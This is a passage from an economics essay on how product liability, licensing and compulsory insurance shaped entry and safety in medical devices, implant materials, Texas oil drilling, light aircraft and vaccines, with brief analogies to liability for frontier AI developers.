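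*Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, the economist Matthew Fiedler's discussion of an earlier draft, raises a serious problem with the injury data. The FDA's database began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996, just as the agency was moving many devices to Class I. This helps explain why hospitalizations apparently fell by 1.77 a year for devices that had averaged only 0.14, a larger drop than was possible. Reports rose in the comparison group, and the estimate counts the difference as an improvement. The 2015 result doesn't settle the matter. Reporting did not expand in the same way that year, so a false improvement caused by the change in reporting would also have been absent.

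Rogers answers some of these objections. Serious injuries reported by people other than manufacturers also fell. When Rogers divided injuries by the number of procedures, which was possible for 15 device types, the improvement was slightly larger. Recalls, which come from separate records, eventually fell to about half the comparison group's level. But the recall data begin only in 2000, and the gap opened about seven years after the moves, so other causes may have contributed.

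The timing of the court rulings also fits the liability explanation poorly. Lohr had already weakened Class II devices' protection from lawsuits two years before the 1998 moves, so those manufacturers had less protection to lose. Overall, the evidence that lighter approval brings in new firms is much stronger than the evidence that liability then makes their products safer.

### Which devices the FDA chose

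The FDA did not choose device types at random. For the 1996 moves to Class I, it used a score based on past deaths and injuries, expected use and medical benefit. In 1998, it required a type to have no recently reported deaths and well-understood safety features. The moves from Class III to Class II usually came after evidence had accumulated for years. The FDA took about ten years to announce the reclassification of soft contact lenses because much of the evidence was in companies' confidential applications.

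The results therefore apply to mature devices at the safer end of their class. Fiedler doubts that the Class III findings would apply to the devices that stayed in that class. Rogers also found that reclassification had better effects on safety for older devices. The estimated effect turned from harmful to beneficial at about 30 years on the market for moves to Class II, and at 63 years for moves to Class I. Neither figure is a precise rule, and the first rests on only 25 device types, but large language models have existed for less than ten years, well short of both.

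For newer products, testing can help create the market. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, used differences between European and American rules to estimate that risk would shut the market down without the information from required testing. They judged American testing requirements close to the best level and thought Europe would gain from requiring more testing.

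### Who pays to be first

A company that introduces a new type of device must also work out with the FDA what evidence its approval requires. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first company to seek approval for a type of high-risk device waited 7.2 months, or 34 per cent, longer than later companies. The first company therefore waited about 28 months and later ones about 21. OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015) describes the sample as 847 approvals across 249 product codes from 1977 to 2007.

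The technology's novelty explained little of the delay, but reviews became meaningfully shorter once the FDA published objective guidelines. Pioneers seem to wait longer mainly because neither they nor the agency knows in advance what evidence will be enough.

Stern estimated that the pioneer's extra wait costs at least 7 per cent of the total expense of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Small firms were less likely to be pioneers, perhaps because they find it harder to pay for the delay. Licensing can therefore affect which firms try something new as well as how many enter. In drugs, by contrast, Carpenter and colleagues found some evidence that the earliest treatments for a disease got approval sooner. Published guidelines could reduce the device pioneer's disadvantage without lowering the standard of evidence.

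### Suppliers who stopped selling to implant makers

Lawsuits can also remove firms that made no defective product. In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw-joint implants. It filed for bankruptcy in June 1990, after its implants began to break apart and damage bone. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) describes what happened when patients then sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied the plastic.

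Each jaw implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars from the implants in total. It faced 651 lawsuits involving 1,605 patients and their spouses. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation lasted ten years and cost it more than $40 million. Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants.

DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60 per cent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the rest would sell only if the implant maker promised to cover any legal costs and proved in advance that it had the insurance or assets to do so.

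Galasso and Luo measured the effect on innovation by comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants because patients' fears and direct lawsuits might explain a fall in patenting there. After 1990, patenting of the remaining implants was 36 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with other devices. The decline grew as more suppliers withdrew, and it included the most valuable patents.

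Foreign implant makers faced American liability law when they sold in the United States, but could more easily buy materials from suppliers outside it. American companies' implant patents fell significantly relative to theirs, which suggests that the loss of materials caused much of the decline. Companies of every size patented less, but the decline was smaller among the six largest, perhaps because they could offer suppliers better guarantees. Some firms moved their research to other devices, but Galasso and Luo calculate that this explains at most 17 per cent of the decline. The figures do not show how many implant companies closed.

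Lawsuits against device makers themselves seem to have narrower effects. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026) found that both defendants and other companies introduced fewer products in the categories that attracted lawsuits. The decline did not spread to other categories, and patenting did not slow.

### Why the richest suppliers withdrew

Galasso and Luo use a simple model to show why a supplier might leave instead of raising its price. Suppose that what implant makers will pay for a unit of material is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a price of p, a fraction 1 − p of them buy. If production costs nothing and each sale brings an expected legal cost of l, the supplier's profit is:

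(p − l)(1 − p)

The most profitable price is (1 + l)/2. With no legal risk, the price is 0.5 and half the implant makers buy. If l is 0.4, the price rises to 0.7 and only 30 per cent buy. Once l reaches 1, no price that anyone would pay covers the risk, so the supplier withdraws. It can still sell to carmakers and textile companies, so it has almost as much reason as before to develop new materials. This is consistent with Galasso and Luo, who found no significant fall in patents for the affected polymers.

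Uncertainty may have mattered as much as the average cost. If DuPont earned $4,000 from jaw implants at five cents each, it supplied material for 80,000, and the $40 million legal bill came to $500 per implant. Some implant makers might have paid that much if both sides had known the figure in advance. But the two sides would have had to agree on the risk of products that DuPont did not design, and DuPont would have had to negotiate with many small buyers over very little revenue. A buyer's promise to cover legal costs is also worth little if the buyer goes bankrupt. DuPont's wealth made it a target for weak cases, which are worth bringing only against a defendant that can pay a large award.

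Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998, which exempted suppliers of materials from liability as long as they took no part in designing or producing the implant. Four to five years later, implant patenting began to recover relative to other devices. Galasso and Luo present this as an illustration, not a precise estimate of the law's effect. The exemption may also leave patients with nobody to sue if an implant maker goes bankrupt.

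### AI developers as suppliers

Galasso and Luo suggest that the same problem could arise in AI and robotics. They expect large suppliers of general-purpose inputs to avoid risky uses when harm is hard to predict and many of their customers are small enough to escape claims through bankruptcy. A frontier developer that sells access to its model is in a similar position. If a start-up uses the model to give medical advice and then fails, injured patients may sue the developer, even if it earned little from that customer. The developer might refuse to serve medical start-ups, or accept only those with substantial insurance. Liability aimed at developers could then reduce the number of companies that build on their models, while changing little for the developers themselves.

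The comparison has limits. DuPont could credibly say that it knew little about jaw implants, and its plastic was the same in every use. An AI developer trains its model to behave in certain ways, can test it on medical questions and may be able to monitor how customers use it. It can prevent more of the harm than DuPont could, so exempting it from liability would give up more deterrence. AI start-ups may also find substitutes more easily than implant makers did, because they can download open-weight models, including some from Chinese companies that American plaintiffs may find hard to sue. If American developers withdrew from risky applications, some start-ups might switch to those models instead of closing.

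## Oil drilling in Texas: liability before and after compulsory insurance

Unlike DuPont, which stopped supplying implant makers because it was rich enough to be worth suing, many small oil companies are judgment-proof. A serious accident could cost more than everything they own. In 2001, Texas passed a law requiring every oil and gas operator to guarantee money for cleanup. The law lets researchers compare liability with and without financial assurance in the same industry.

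### How a judgment-proof firm saves money

Suppose two firms run identical operations but differ in how much they could pay in damages. Each has a 1 per cent chance a year of an accident that would do $100 million of harm. A precaution costing $0.3 million a year would halve that chance, preventing $0.5 million of expected harm a year, so it is worth taking.

| | Firm with $1 billion | Firm with $10 million |
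|---|---|---|
| Most it could pay after an accident | $100 million | $10 million |
| Expected damages without the precaution | $1 million | $0.1 million |
| Expected damages with the precaution | $0.5 million | $0.05 million |
| Saving from the precaution | $0.5 million | $0.05 million |
| Takes the precaution? | Yes | No |
| Total yearly cost | $0.8 million | $0.1 million |

The small firm is twice as dangerous, yet its costs are $0.7 million a year lower because its victims bear most of the harm. Liability alone can therefore help careless firms undercut careful ones. In this example, the precaution pays for itself only if a firm has at least $60 million in assets.

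The economist Steven Shavell developed the theory in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), concluding that firms that cannot pay for all the harm they cause take too little care. Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, add that too much money flows into hazardous industries, because a business can be profitable for its owners even if it does society more harm than good.

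Some economists later argued that a firm close to bankruptcy might take as much care as it should, or even more, since any money it saved on safety would go to the victims after an accident. Van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, replied that shareholders would pay that money to themselves as dividends first, so safety spending would still cost them its full amount.

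In their model, if large firms are no better than small ones at producing or at preventing accidents, liability leaves only the smallest firms in business. However, a large firm can spread the cost of an accident over more output. Let k be a firm's size and q its accident rate per unit of capacity. Liability is certain to favour large firms if, at any given spending on safety per unit:

(∂q/∂k) × (k/q) ≤ −1

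This means a firm's total number of accidents does not rise as it grows, so a company with 100 wells would need to have no more accidents than a company with one. Few industries are likely to meet this condition, but a smaller safety advantage can be enough where accidents rarely bankrupt a firm.

Compulsory insurance can take away the small firm's advantage. Suppose the firm with $10 million must insure the full $100 million, and the insurer has no expenses of its own. If the insurer can check for the precaution, it charges $1 million without it and $0.5 million with it. The firm then takes the precaution and pays $0.8 million in total for the precaution and the premium, the same as its large rival. If the insurer cannot check, it charges $1 million either way. The firm then stays careless, has higher costs than its large rival, and may close. The requirement can thus work through adaptation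 or selection, depending on what the insurer can check. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) notes, in a discussion of frontier AI, that the insurance has to be compulsory because a judgment-proof firm gains nothing by insuring against claims it can already escape.

### Small firms in hazardous industries, 1967 to 1980

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for signs that American companies were using small firms to avoid liability for hazards that take years to cause illness, such as workplace carcinogens. By the time workers fall ill, the company may have closed, and state laws generally let people pursue its former shareholders for only three to five years. A large company might therefore hand its most dangerous work to a small one.

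Ringleb and Wiggins studied small-firm entry between 1967 and 1980, when liability for harm to workers was rising sharply. They used a regression to relate entry to how often each industry exposed its workers to proven or suspected carcinogens. Small firms entered the more dangerous industries at a higher rate, an association that van 't Veld and colleagues describe as strong. Hansmann and Kraakman read the study as evidence that avoiding liability was the main motive for a very large proportion of small entrants. But an association between danger and entry cannot establish motive, and there are other explanations.

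Hamilton (1998), in *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules*, showed that stricter liability can attract new firms even when every firm can pay its debts. Suppose the damage from an accident at a firm with output y is b + βy², so that it rises faster than output. In Hamilton's example, each firm's best output is √(b/β). If a change in the law quadruples β, each firm halves its output. Unless customers also halve their purchases, more firms can enter. This entry does not make the industry more careless, because the new firms bear the full cost of their accidents.

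It is also unclear how many of the small firms were new businesses because, as Hansmann and Kraakman point out, Ringleb and Wiggins did not report how many were subsidiaries of larger companies. A subsidiary may keep the same managers and safety culture as before, so an industry could gain many firms without changing much in practice. But a later study of the same data, by Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, found more direct evidence that companies in hazardous industries were giving up stages of production.

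Oil shipping shows that large firms do not always want to pass on their risks. After the Exxon Valdez tanker spill in Alaska, the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 in effect removed the dollar limits on liability for oil spills. Single-ship companies' share of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States rose from 29.6 per cent in 1980 to 45.5 per cent in 1991, although most of that period came before the Act. Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, found that the major oil companies carried more of their own crude oil in American waters after the Act than before, both in total and as a share, although observers had expected them to leave shipping to such contractors. A contractor with little to lose takes less care, and Brooks argues that the extra accidents can cost the oil company more than it saves by hiring the contractor.

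### How Texas phased in the requirement

A 1991 rule introduced a partial bond requirement in Texas, and the law of June 2001 extended it to every operator from March 2002. Texas accepts several kinds of guarantee. Zwiener's *H.B. No. 3044*, a later bill to amend the rules, lists a bond, a letter of credit, a cash deposit and prepaid insurance for plugging a particular well. Plugging means sealing a well at the end of its life so that it does not leak into groundwater or the air. With a surety bond, the operator pays a surety company, which promises to cover the debt up to a set amount if the operator does not.

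According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers set premiums based on a driller's ability to pay for environmental damage and its safety record. A company could therefore lower its premium by improving its record. But a careful company with few assets would still look riskier than an equally careful rich one, so this pricing selects partly for wealth.

Most Texas operators were small. Boomhower's online appendix gives figures for 8,235 companies that produced oil or gas between 1996 and 2002. A fifth had annual revenue below $27,000, and four-fifths had less than about $1.05 million. The largest had almost $2.3 billion. Boomhower puts the cost of contaminating a single water source at roughly $4.3 million, about four years' revenue for a company at the 80th percentile.

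*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) uses the timing of licence renewals in Texas, where every operator must renew annually in a month that depends on when it first registered. Each operator had to show its bond at its first renewal after the rule took effect, so the requirement spread through the industry between March 2002 and February 2003. In September 2002, for example, a company with an April renewal already needed a bond, while a company with a November renewal did not, though both faced the same oil price. Operators could not choose their month, and those with different months did not differ significantly in production or number of leases.

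This makes the findings on output unusually reliable. The environmental findings come from a weaker method, comparing the years before and after the change, so Boomhower checked some of them against Louisiana, which had no such reform at the time.

### Which companies left

The requirement raised the share of companies leaving the industry each year by 5 to 7 percentage points, from about 10 per cent. The table divides companies into fifths by size and counts companies with related owners as one company. Orphan wells are unplugged wells whose operator has stopped producing and let its licence lapse. The table counts them per 100 leases held by departing companies. Asterisks mark effects that are not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

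| Size of company | Yearly exit rate without the bond | Effect of the bond (points) | Orphan wells without the bond | Effect of the bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 20.8% | +9.8 | 14.2 | −8.8* |
| Second | 15.8% | +10.9 | 8.6 | −5.9 |
| Third | 9.0% | +5.4 | 6.1 | −5.0 |
| Fourth | 5.3% | +3.6* | 5.1 | −0.5* |
| Largest fifth | 4.3% | +1.4* | 2.1 | −1.6* |

The comparison with Louisiana has the same pattern, with no significant effect on the largest two-fifths of companies. It gives a much bigger effect for the smallest fifth, almost 25 points, but that estimate is based on only 150 Louisiana companies of that size.

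Some of these companies might have closed soon anyway. Among companies that had been producing since before 1997, the exit rate averaged 8 per cent in the four years before the requirement, jumped to 14.9 per cent in 2002 and then fell to between 5 and 6 per cent for several years. The bond may have brought failures forward, although rising oil prices would also have kept more companies in business after 2002.

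Among the companies that stayed, the smallest four-fifths produced about 5 per cent less when they became bonded. Licence renewals in neighbouring years had no measurable effect on output.

Many of their wells went to other operators instead of closing. The smallest three-fifths of companies transferred 15.6 per cent of their leases in the year the rules changed, compared with 9 per cent in neighbouring years. For their most productive leases, the rate rose from 3.9 to 12.8 per cent. The transfers clustered in the month of the seller's licence renewal, when it would have needed a bond, and the two months before. Most of the production went to larger companies with better environmental records, but some high-cost production ended. Boomhower thinks the oil and gas no longer produced may have cost society more than it was worth.

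### What happened to wells and water

Departing companies left behind a total of about 16 orphan wells a month before the insurance requirement and about three a month afterwards. Boomhower counted orphan wells from a 2014 list that omits those the state had already plugged. Because the state had more time to plug the older wells, the true fall may have been larger.

After insurance became compulsory, violations of the rules on water protection and plugging inactive wells fell by about 25 per cent across the industry and by 33 per cent among the smallest four-fifths of companies, weighting companies by their leases. Large companies' conduct hardly changed, as the theory predicts for firms that could already pay for the harm they caused. Before the change, the small companies had committed about three times as many violations per lease as the industry as a whole. Rules that favour large firms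 therefore also favour safer ones in this industry, which is not true of many others.

Blowouts, in which a well releases oil or gas uncontrollably, fell by 69 per cent relative to the number of active drilling rigs, or by 51 per cent compared with Louisiana. Boomhower could not reliably match half the blowout records to companies, so the figures do not show whether small companies caused the improvement. The Texas regulator changed eight other rules in 2001 and 2002, but most were procedural and unlikely to have had such effects.

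### How much of the improvement came from exit

*Risky business* reports that the companies with the worst environmental records left the industry and that the small companies that remained also improved. It does not say how much each change contributed, but the published figures allow a rough estimate for water violations.

On average, the requirement raised the exit rate among the smallest four-fifths of companies by 7.4 percentage points. Suppose the companies that left because of it held 7.4 per cent of small companies' leases. In the decomposition used earlier, the contribution of their exit is their share of leases times the gap between their violation rate and the average.

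If the small companies that closed broke the rules twice as often as the average small company, their departure lowered violations by 7.4 per cent, less than a quarter of the 33 per cent fall. If they broke the rules three times as often, their departure accounts for a little under half of the fall. They would have had to break the rules more than five times as often to account for all of it. The true share is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the companies that closed tended to be the smallest and so held fewer leases. Unless their records were extremely bad, most of the improvement among small companies came from those that stayed, either because they took more care or because they gave up their most troublesome wells.

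The fall in orphan wells is harder to split between companies that changed their behavior and companies that left. Some companies must have sold or plugged wells that they would once have abandoned. The companies most likely to abandon wells may also have left during the first year. Companies that left to avoid the new requirement never posted the new bond, so the reform did nothing to secure the wells they left behind.

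### Old wells sold to small companies

Bonds have not stopped wells from ending up with companies that cannot afford to plug them. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) followed hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. About 8 per cent changed operators in a typical year. Low-revenue wells changed hands most often and tended to go to companies with lower revenue than the seller.

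Such a sale can benefit both companies. Suppose an old well will earn another $30,000 and then cost $100,000 to plug. A large company that expects to pay for the plugging would lose $70,000 by keeping the well, so it would be better off giving it away. A small company that plans to walk away and forfeit a $10,000 bond would gain $20,000. If the bond were $100,000, the small company would lose as much as the large one, and the sale would make sense only if the small company could run the well more cheaply.

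Some of these sales are efficient, because small companies can often keep the wells in production. Transferred wells produce about as much as similar wells that stay with their owners. Those sold to small companies produce less but are more likely to remain in production. But NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that transferred wells no longer producing were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later.

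The size of the buyer matters too. Compared with idle wells that large companies kept, those sold by a large company to a small one were about 9 percentage points less likely to have been plugged, and those sold between two small companies were about 13 points less likely. Idle wells that small companies kept were also about 4 points less likely to be plugged, so sales alone do not explain the lower plugging rates. These comparisons also do not prove that sellers meant to escape the cost of plugging, since a buyer may leave a well unplugged in the hope of restarting it.

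This kind of selection works against the effect of the 2002 reform. When Texas introduced the insurance requirement, productive leases moved from small companies to larger ones with better records. But as wells age and the bill for plugging them approaches, the least valuable ones tend to pass from larger companies to small ones with worse records.

### How large the guarantee has to be

The bond's effect on safety depends on its size. In the example of the $100 million accident, suppose the firm with $10 million had to insure only $20 million of harm. Victims could then recover up to $30 million, but the precaution would save the firm only $0.15 million a year in damages and premiums, half of what it costs. The firm would need $50 million of cover before the precaution became worthwhile. A requirement below that level would increase victims' compensation without making the firm safer.

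Plugging should be easier to secure than a rare disaster, because everyone knows that wells must eventually be plugged and roughly what that will cost. But governments have often asked for too little. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2025), a group that monitors federal spending, compares a 2019 average bond of $2,122 per well on federal land with an average reclamation cost of $71,000. An operator that walked away would lose the bond but avoid the much larger reclamation cost. The federal minimum is now higher, at $500,000 for all of an operator's wells in one state (Taxpayers for Common Sense, *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding*, 2026), but that is enough to reclaim only seven wells at the average cost, far too little for a company with hundreds.

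More than two decades after Texas made bonds compulsory, the state had more than 150,000 inactive wells and nearly 8,900 orphan wells (The Texas Tribune, 2025). According to the energy analyst Cowan, the state's taxpayers are increasingly paying to clean up orphan wells in place of the companies that drilled them. From September 2027, the state must enforce new rules that make owners responsible for plugging wells that are no longer useful.

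Utah has tied the size of the guarantee more closely to risk. The Environmental Defense Fund's *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026) describes rules there that require more money from companies with many low-producing wells and limit their use of a single bond to cover all of them. This targets the companies most likely to abandon wells, but they are also the least able to raise the money. If a regulator waits until a well is nearly worthless, the owner may leave instead of paying, as some Texas companies did in 2002. Regulators can collect the money more easily while the well is profitable, or when a large company wants permission to sell it.

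## Light aircraft and vaccines: when liability drives out established makers

Compulsory bonds in Texas removed companies that had too little to lose. In the 1980s, many American makers of light aircraft and childhood vaccines, which had a great deal to lose, stopped production while lawsuits against them multiplied. Congress responded by limiting lawsuits against both industries.

### The collapse of light aircraft production

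Cessna, Beech and Piper dominated the American market for light aircraft. Most of their planes went into general aviation, meaning all civil flying except the commercial airlines. GAO's *General Aviation* (2001), a review by Congress's audit office, reports that American manufacturers shipped about 18,000 general aviation aircraft in 1978 and only 928 in 1994. Sales of piston-engined planes, the kind most private pilots fly, fell from about 14,000 to 555 (Rodriguez, *Tort Reform & GARA*, 2005). Cessna stopped making them in 1986, Beech shut most of its single-engine production lines, and Piper filed for bankruptcy in 1991.

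The manufacturers blamed lawsuits. In 1963, California's Supreme Court adopted strict liability, under which a company pays for harm from a defective product even if the company was not negligent, and courts in other states followed. The industry's spending on claims and legal defence rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. Beech studied 203 crashes and found that federal investigators had attributed none of them to a defect in design or manufacture. Claimants still sought an average of $10 million, and each case cost Beech about $530,000. Cessna's chairman called unlimited exposure to lawsuits the only reason the company had closed its single-engine lines.

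Tarry and Truitt (1995), in *Rhetoric and Reality*, doubted that liability was the most important cause. Dealers had bought planes in the late 1970s to resell at a profit as prices rose, and flying schools had ordered more because veterans were rushing to use training subsidies they feared would end. Then fuel prices soared, interest rates reached 19 per cent and the economy shrank. Buyers could choose from thousands of nearly new planes, many of which would last 30 years. Tax changes in the 1980s also raised the effective price of a new plane by about 10 per cent, according to Works in Progress' *Planes, claims and automobiles* (2022).

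The timing supports the sceptics. Production fell from 17,890 in 1979 to 11,877 in 1980, by the National Academies' figures, and AIN (2024), an aviation news service, puts 1985 shipments at about 2,500. Roughly nine-tenths of the eventual fall had happened by then, but liability insurance became drastically more expensive only in the middle of the decade. Sales of other fuel-hungry luxuries also collapsed, with spending on private boats falling by 66 per cent between 1979 and 1982. But boat sales had recovered by 1985, while aircraft production stayed low until the law changed. Liability is therefore probably a better explanation for the factories staying closed than for the initial fall in sales.

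Some of the lawsuits had merit. In the 1950s, federal investigators warned that the V-shaped tail of the Beech Bonanza could fail in flight. An internal study in 1958 found that a conventional tail would cost about $1,000 more per plane. Beech, an established company, kept the design and denied the defect for more than 25 years, until losing an important case in 1985 made it change its conduct.

### Why an old fleet is a burden

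In 1987, the three companies put their liability costs at $70,000 to $100,000 for every plane they built. Tarry and Truitt show how such a figure can arise, using the example of a company that has 100,000 planes in service, builds 200 a year and pays $20 million a year for liability insurance. The insurance costs $100,000 per new plane, but only $200 per plane in service. If the company still built 5,000 planes a year, the same insurance would cost $4,000 per new plane. A fall in sales for any reason therefore raises the liability cost per new plane.

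A new company has no old planes in service. If it also built 200 planes a year, it would pay $40,000 in its first year and $400,000 in its tenth, at $200 per plane in service, compared with $20 million for the old company.

An established maker that stops production avoids lawsuits over new planes but remains liable for the ones it has already sold. Cessna spent almost $25 million a year on lawsuits during the eight years when it made no piston planes, about as much as it had once spent on research and development. The cost of the old fleet uses up money for new designs and makes the whole company harder to insure, though in principle it should not affect the decision to build one more plane, since the company bears it either way. Cessna and Beech also sold profitable business jets, so a large award over a cheap piston plane could take money they had earned from the jets.

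A frontier developer that runs its models only on its own computers can limit this kind of exposure by switching off old versions. Developers that release models for download don't have this option, because they cannot recall the copies people already have.

### The 1994 act and the return of production

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 bars most lawsuits against the maker of a plane once the plane is 18 years old. It covers aircraft with fewer than 20 seats that are not flying scheduled passenger services. The theory is that a serious design defect should come to light within 18 years. A replacement part starts its own 18-year period. The act also makes an exception for misrepresentation, which Rodriguez thinks would have allowed lawsuits over the Bonanza's tail. Pilots' associations lobbied hard for the act, even though it limited their members' right to sue, because they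 wanted the manufacturers back.

About 70 per cent of general aviation aircraft were already more than 18 years old when the act passed. If the old company's fleet in the example had the same share of planes over 18, and those planes caused as many claims as newer ones, the company's bill would fall from $20 million to $6 million. An entrant would save nothing until its first plane turned 18, although the act would limit its future exposure. The act therefore gave established makers the most immediate help.

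Shipments tripled to 2,816 by 2000, and piston plane shipments nearly quadrupled. Cessna reopened its piston lines in 1996, Piper emerged from bankruptcy, and new companies entered the market. One large manufacturer told GAO that it was defending about 80 lawsuits, down from about 900 in the early 1980s. However, the economy was also growing strongly, and state and local governments had offered Cessna free land, tax relief and $20 million in cash. The average price of a new piston plane rose 25 per cent after inflation between 1994 and 1999, partly because manufacturers were building more advanced models.

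Some of the legal risk moved to other businesses. Rodriguez reports that insurance rates tripled for some repair shops and for some firms that rent out planes or train pilots, as injured people looked for someone else to sue.

The recovery was small. Manufacturers delivered 1,782 piston planes in 2025, according to AOPA's *Aircraft market steady in 2025*, about an eighth of the 1978 figure. Cirrus, a newer company, delivered the most general aviation aircraft that year, 797 including jets, according to Shay's *One Aircraft Category Dominates General Aviation Aircraft Deliveries*. Textron, which now owns Cessna and Beech, delivered 639.

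### Fewer accidents after owners lost the right to sue

Helland and Tabarrok (2008) found in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* that planes had fewer accidents once their makers were protected from lawsuits, though one might expect that protection to make flying more dangerous.

They begin with a model in which both owner and maker can prevent accidents. Let Π be the probability that no accident happens, L the loss if one does, and s the share of the loss that the maker must pay. The owner takes care e, at a cost of g(e), and the maker takes care q, at a cost of C(q). Each spends on safety until the next dollar would save less than a dollar of its own expected loss:

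- owner: (1 − s) × L × ∂Π/∂e = g′(e)
- maker: s × L × ∂Π/∂q = C′(q)

If s is 0.6, the owner gains only 40 cents from each dollar of loss prevented, and the maker gains 60. Lowering s makes owners more careful and makers less careful, so the effect on accidents is usually unclear. But the maker of an 18-year-old plane chose its design long ago, so ending the maker's liability for that plane changes only the owner's incentives.

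Helland and Tabarrok followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003. They compared planes over and under 18 years old before and after the act, controlling for model, year of manufacture and the gradual effects of age. The act reduced the yearly chance of an accident by about 11 per cent, from a base of 0.74 per cent. Planes that turned 18 after 1994 showed almost the same fall. The effect disappeared when Helland and Tabarrok reran the test as if the act had passed in 1987, so turning 18 did not by itself make planes safer. Tabarrok's 2013 Marginal Revolution post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*, gives the final published estimate as 13.6 per cent.

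Owners seem to have flown less and taken more care. The share of planes in active use fell by about 5 per cent, and night flying, which is more dangerous, fell sharply. To measure precautions, Helland and Tabarrok looked at accidents that investigators blamed entirely on the weather, since these should happen to careful and careless pilots alike. In these accidents, exempt planes were more likely to have had an inspection in the past year, and their pilots were more likely to have filed a flight plan and worn seat belts.

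The evidence that the act saved lives is weaker. Helland and Tabarrok estimated that an 11 per cent fall in accidents would mean about 58 fewer deaths a year. But when they separated minor from major accidents, only minor accidents fell, by nearly 100 per cent, which they considered too large to be credible. The study also can't show whether manufacturers took less care over new planes, because it was designed to hold manufacturers' choices constant.

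Liability may also have made flying more dangerous by keeping old planes in use. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, estimated that the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 per cent between 1981 and 2000. They attribute the ageing to liability, which they say cut sales of new planes by 90 per cent. If recession and overproduction caused much of that fall, liability accounts for less of the rise in the accident rate.

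### Vaccine makers and the compensation fund

In the early 1980s, parents sued the makers of DTP vaccine, which protects children against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). The claims filed in 1984 came to $1.3 billion, more than 20 times that year's sales of the vaccine, according to Vaxopedia's *About Those Lawsuits That Almost Put Vaccine Manufacturers out of Business* (2019). The companies won most of the cases, but that year's sales of less than $65 million could hardly cover even the cost of their defence.

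By the end of 1985, only one company still made pertussis vaccine in the United States, according to an NDSU handout, *The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (NVICP) and Vaccine Manufacturer Liability* (2025). *How the Fall of Vaccine Manufacturers Could Impact Public Health*, an article on the pro-vaccination blog Shot of Prevention, reports that the number of vaccine manufacturers fell from 26 in 1967 to three in 1986. It attributes the decline to lawsuits, but the count starts well before the 1980s, so other causes may explain part of the decline.

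The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 created a fund that compensates injured people without requiring them to prove fault. A tax on each dose pays for it. People must apply to the fund before suing a manufacturer, but they may reject the fund's decision and go to court. The programme began in October 1988. New lawsuits against DTP suppliers fell from 255 in 1986 to 50 in 1989, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet. Even with a tax of $4.56, the vaccine's price was 13 per cent lower than in 1986.

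The act kept the remaining suppliers in business, but it did not bring back a market with many suppliers. In 2025, pertussis vaccines for young American children came from Sanofi, GSK and a joint venture between Sanofi and Merck. One likely reason is that entering a market costs more than staying in it. Suppose vaccine sales leave $12 million a year to cover fixed costs, split equally among the suppliers. An existing plant costs $2 million a year to keep open, while building a new one and getting its vaccine approved adds another $2 million a year in financing costs. Six existing companies could survive, but a newcomer would need $4 million a year, so it would enter only if it had at most two competitors. If lawsuits cut the number of companies from six to three, ending the lawsuits would not bring in a fourth.

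In July 2025, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., promised to overhaul the compensation programme, and Representative Paul Gosar introduced a bill to let people sue vaccine makers directly. If Congress removed the makers' protection from lawsuits, companies might leave again, and the cost of approval would make them hard to replace. The benefit that Helland and Tabarrok found in aviation is a poor guide to vaccines, because a child's family can do much less than a pilot to prevent an injury.

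### Why liability attracts some firms and drives away others

The same liability rule can drive out a rich company and attract a poor one. Suppose a product earns $2 million a year before legal costs and carries a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $500 million award. A company with $1 billion in assets has an expected legal cost of $5 million a year, so it leaves. A company with $10 million enters, because it can't lose more than it has and its expected cost is therefore $100,000 a year. But if approval costs $30 million, the small company can't enter either, and customers may have no supplier.

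As the established aircraft makers withdrew, companies selling kits for home assembly took over part of the market. Kit makers are harder to sue because the buyer builds the plane, and amateur-built planes do not need the design approval that factory models do. From 1989 to 1992, kits accounted for more new single-engine registrations than the traditional manufacturers did. Nelson and Drews report that homebuilt planes have higher accident and fatality rates, so the shift to kits probably made flying less safe. Vaccines have no legal equivalent of the kit plane, and no small companies replaced the ones that left DTP production.

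Established firms are most likely to leave a market when the product brings in little of their income, when claims are hard to predict or insure, and when the harm is largely outside their control. They may stay if they can prevent the harm better than a contractor could, as the major oil companies did in American waters after 1990. Judgment-proof firms are most likely to enter where they can start cheaply, without approval or a bond.

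These problems need different remedies. Compulsory insurance can keep out judgment-proof firms, but it would not have kept Cessna building piston planes when insurers were leaving the market. Protection from lawsuits can bring an established maker back, but it would have made it even cheaper for a small Texas oil company to abandon a well.

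## Airlines and airliners: open entry under strict safety certification

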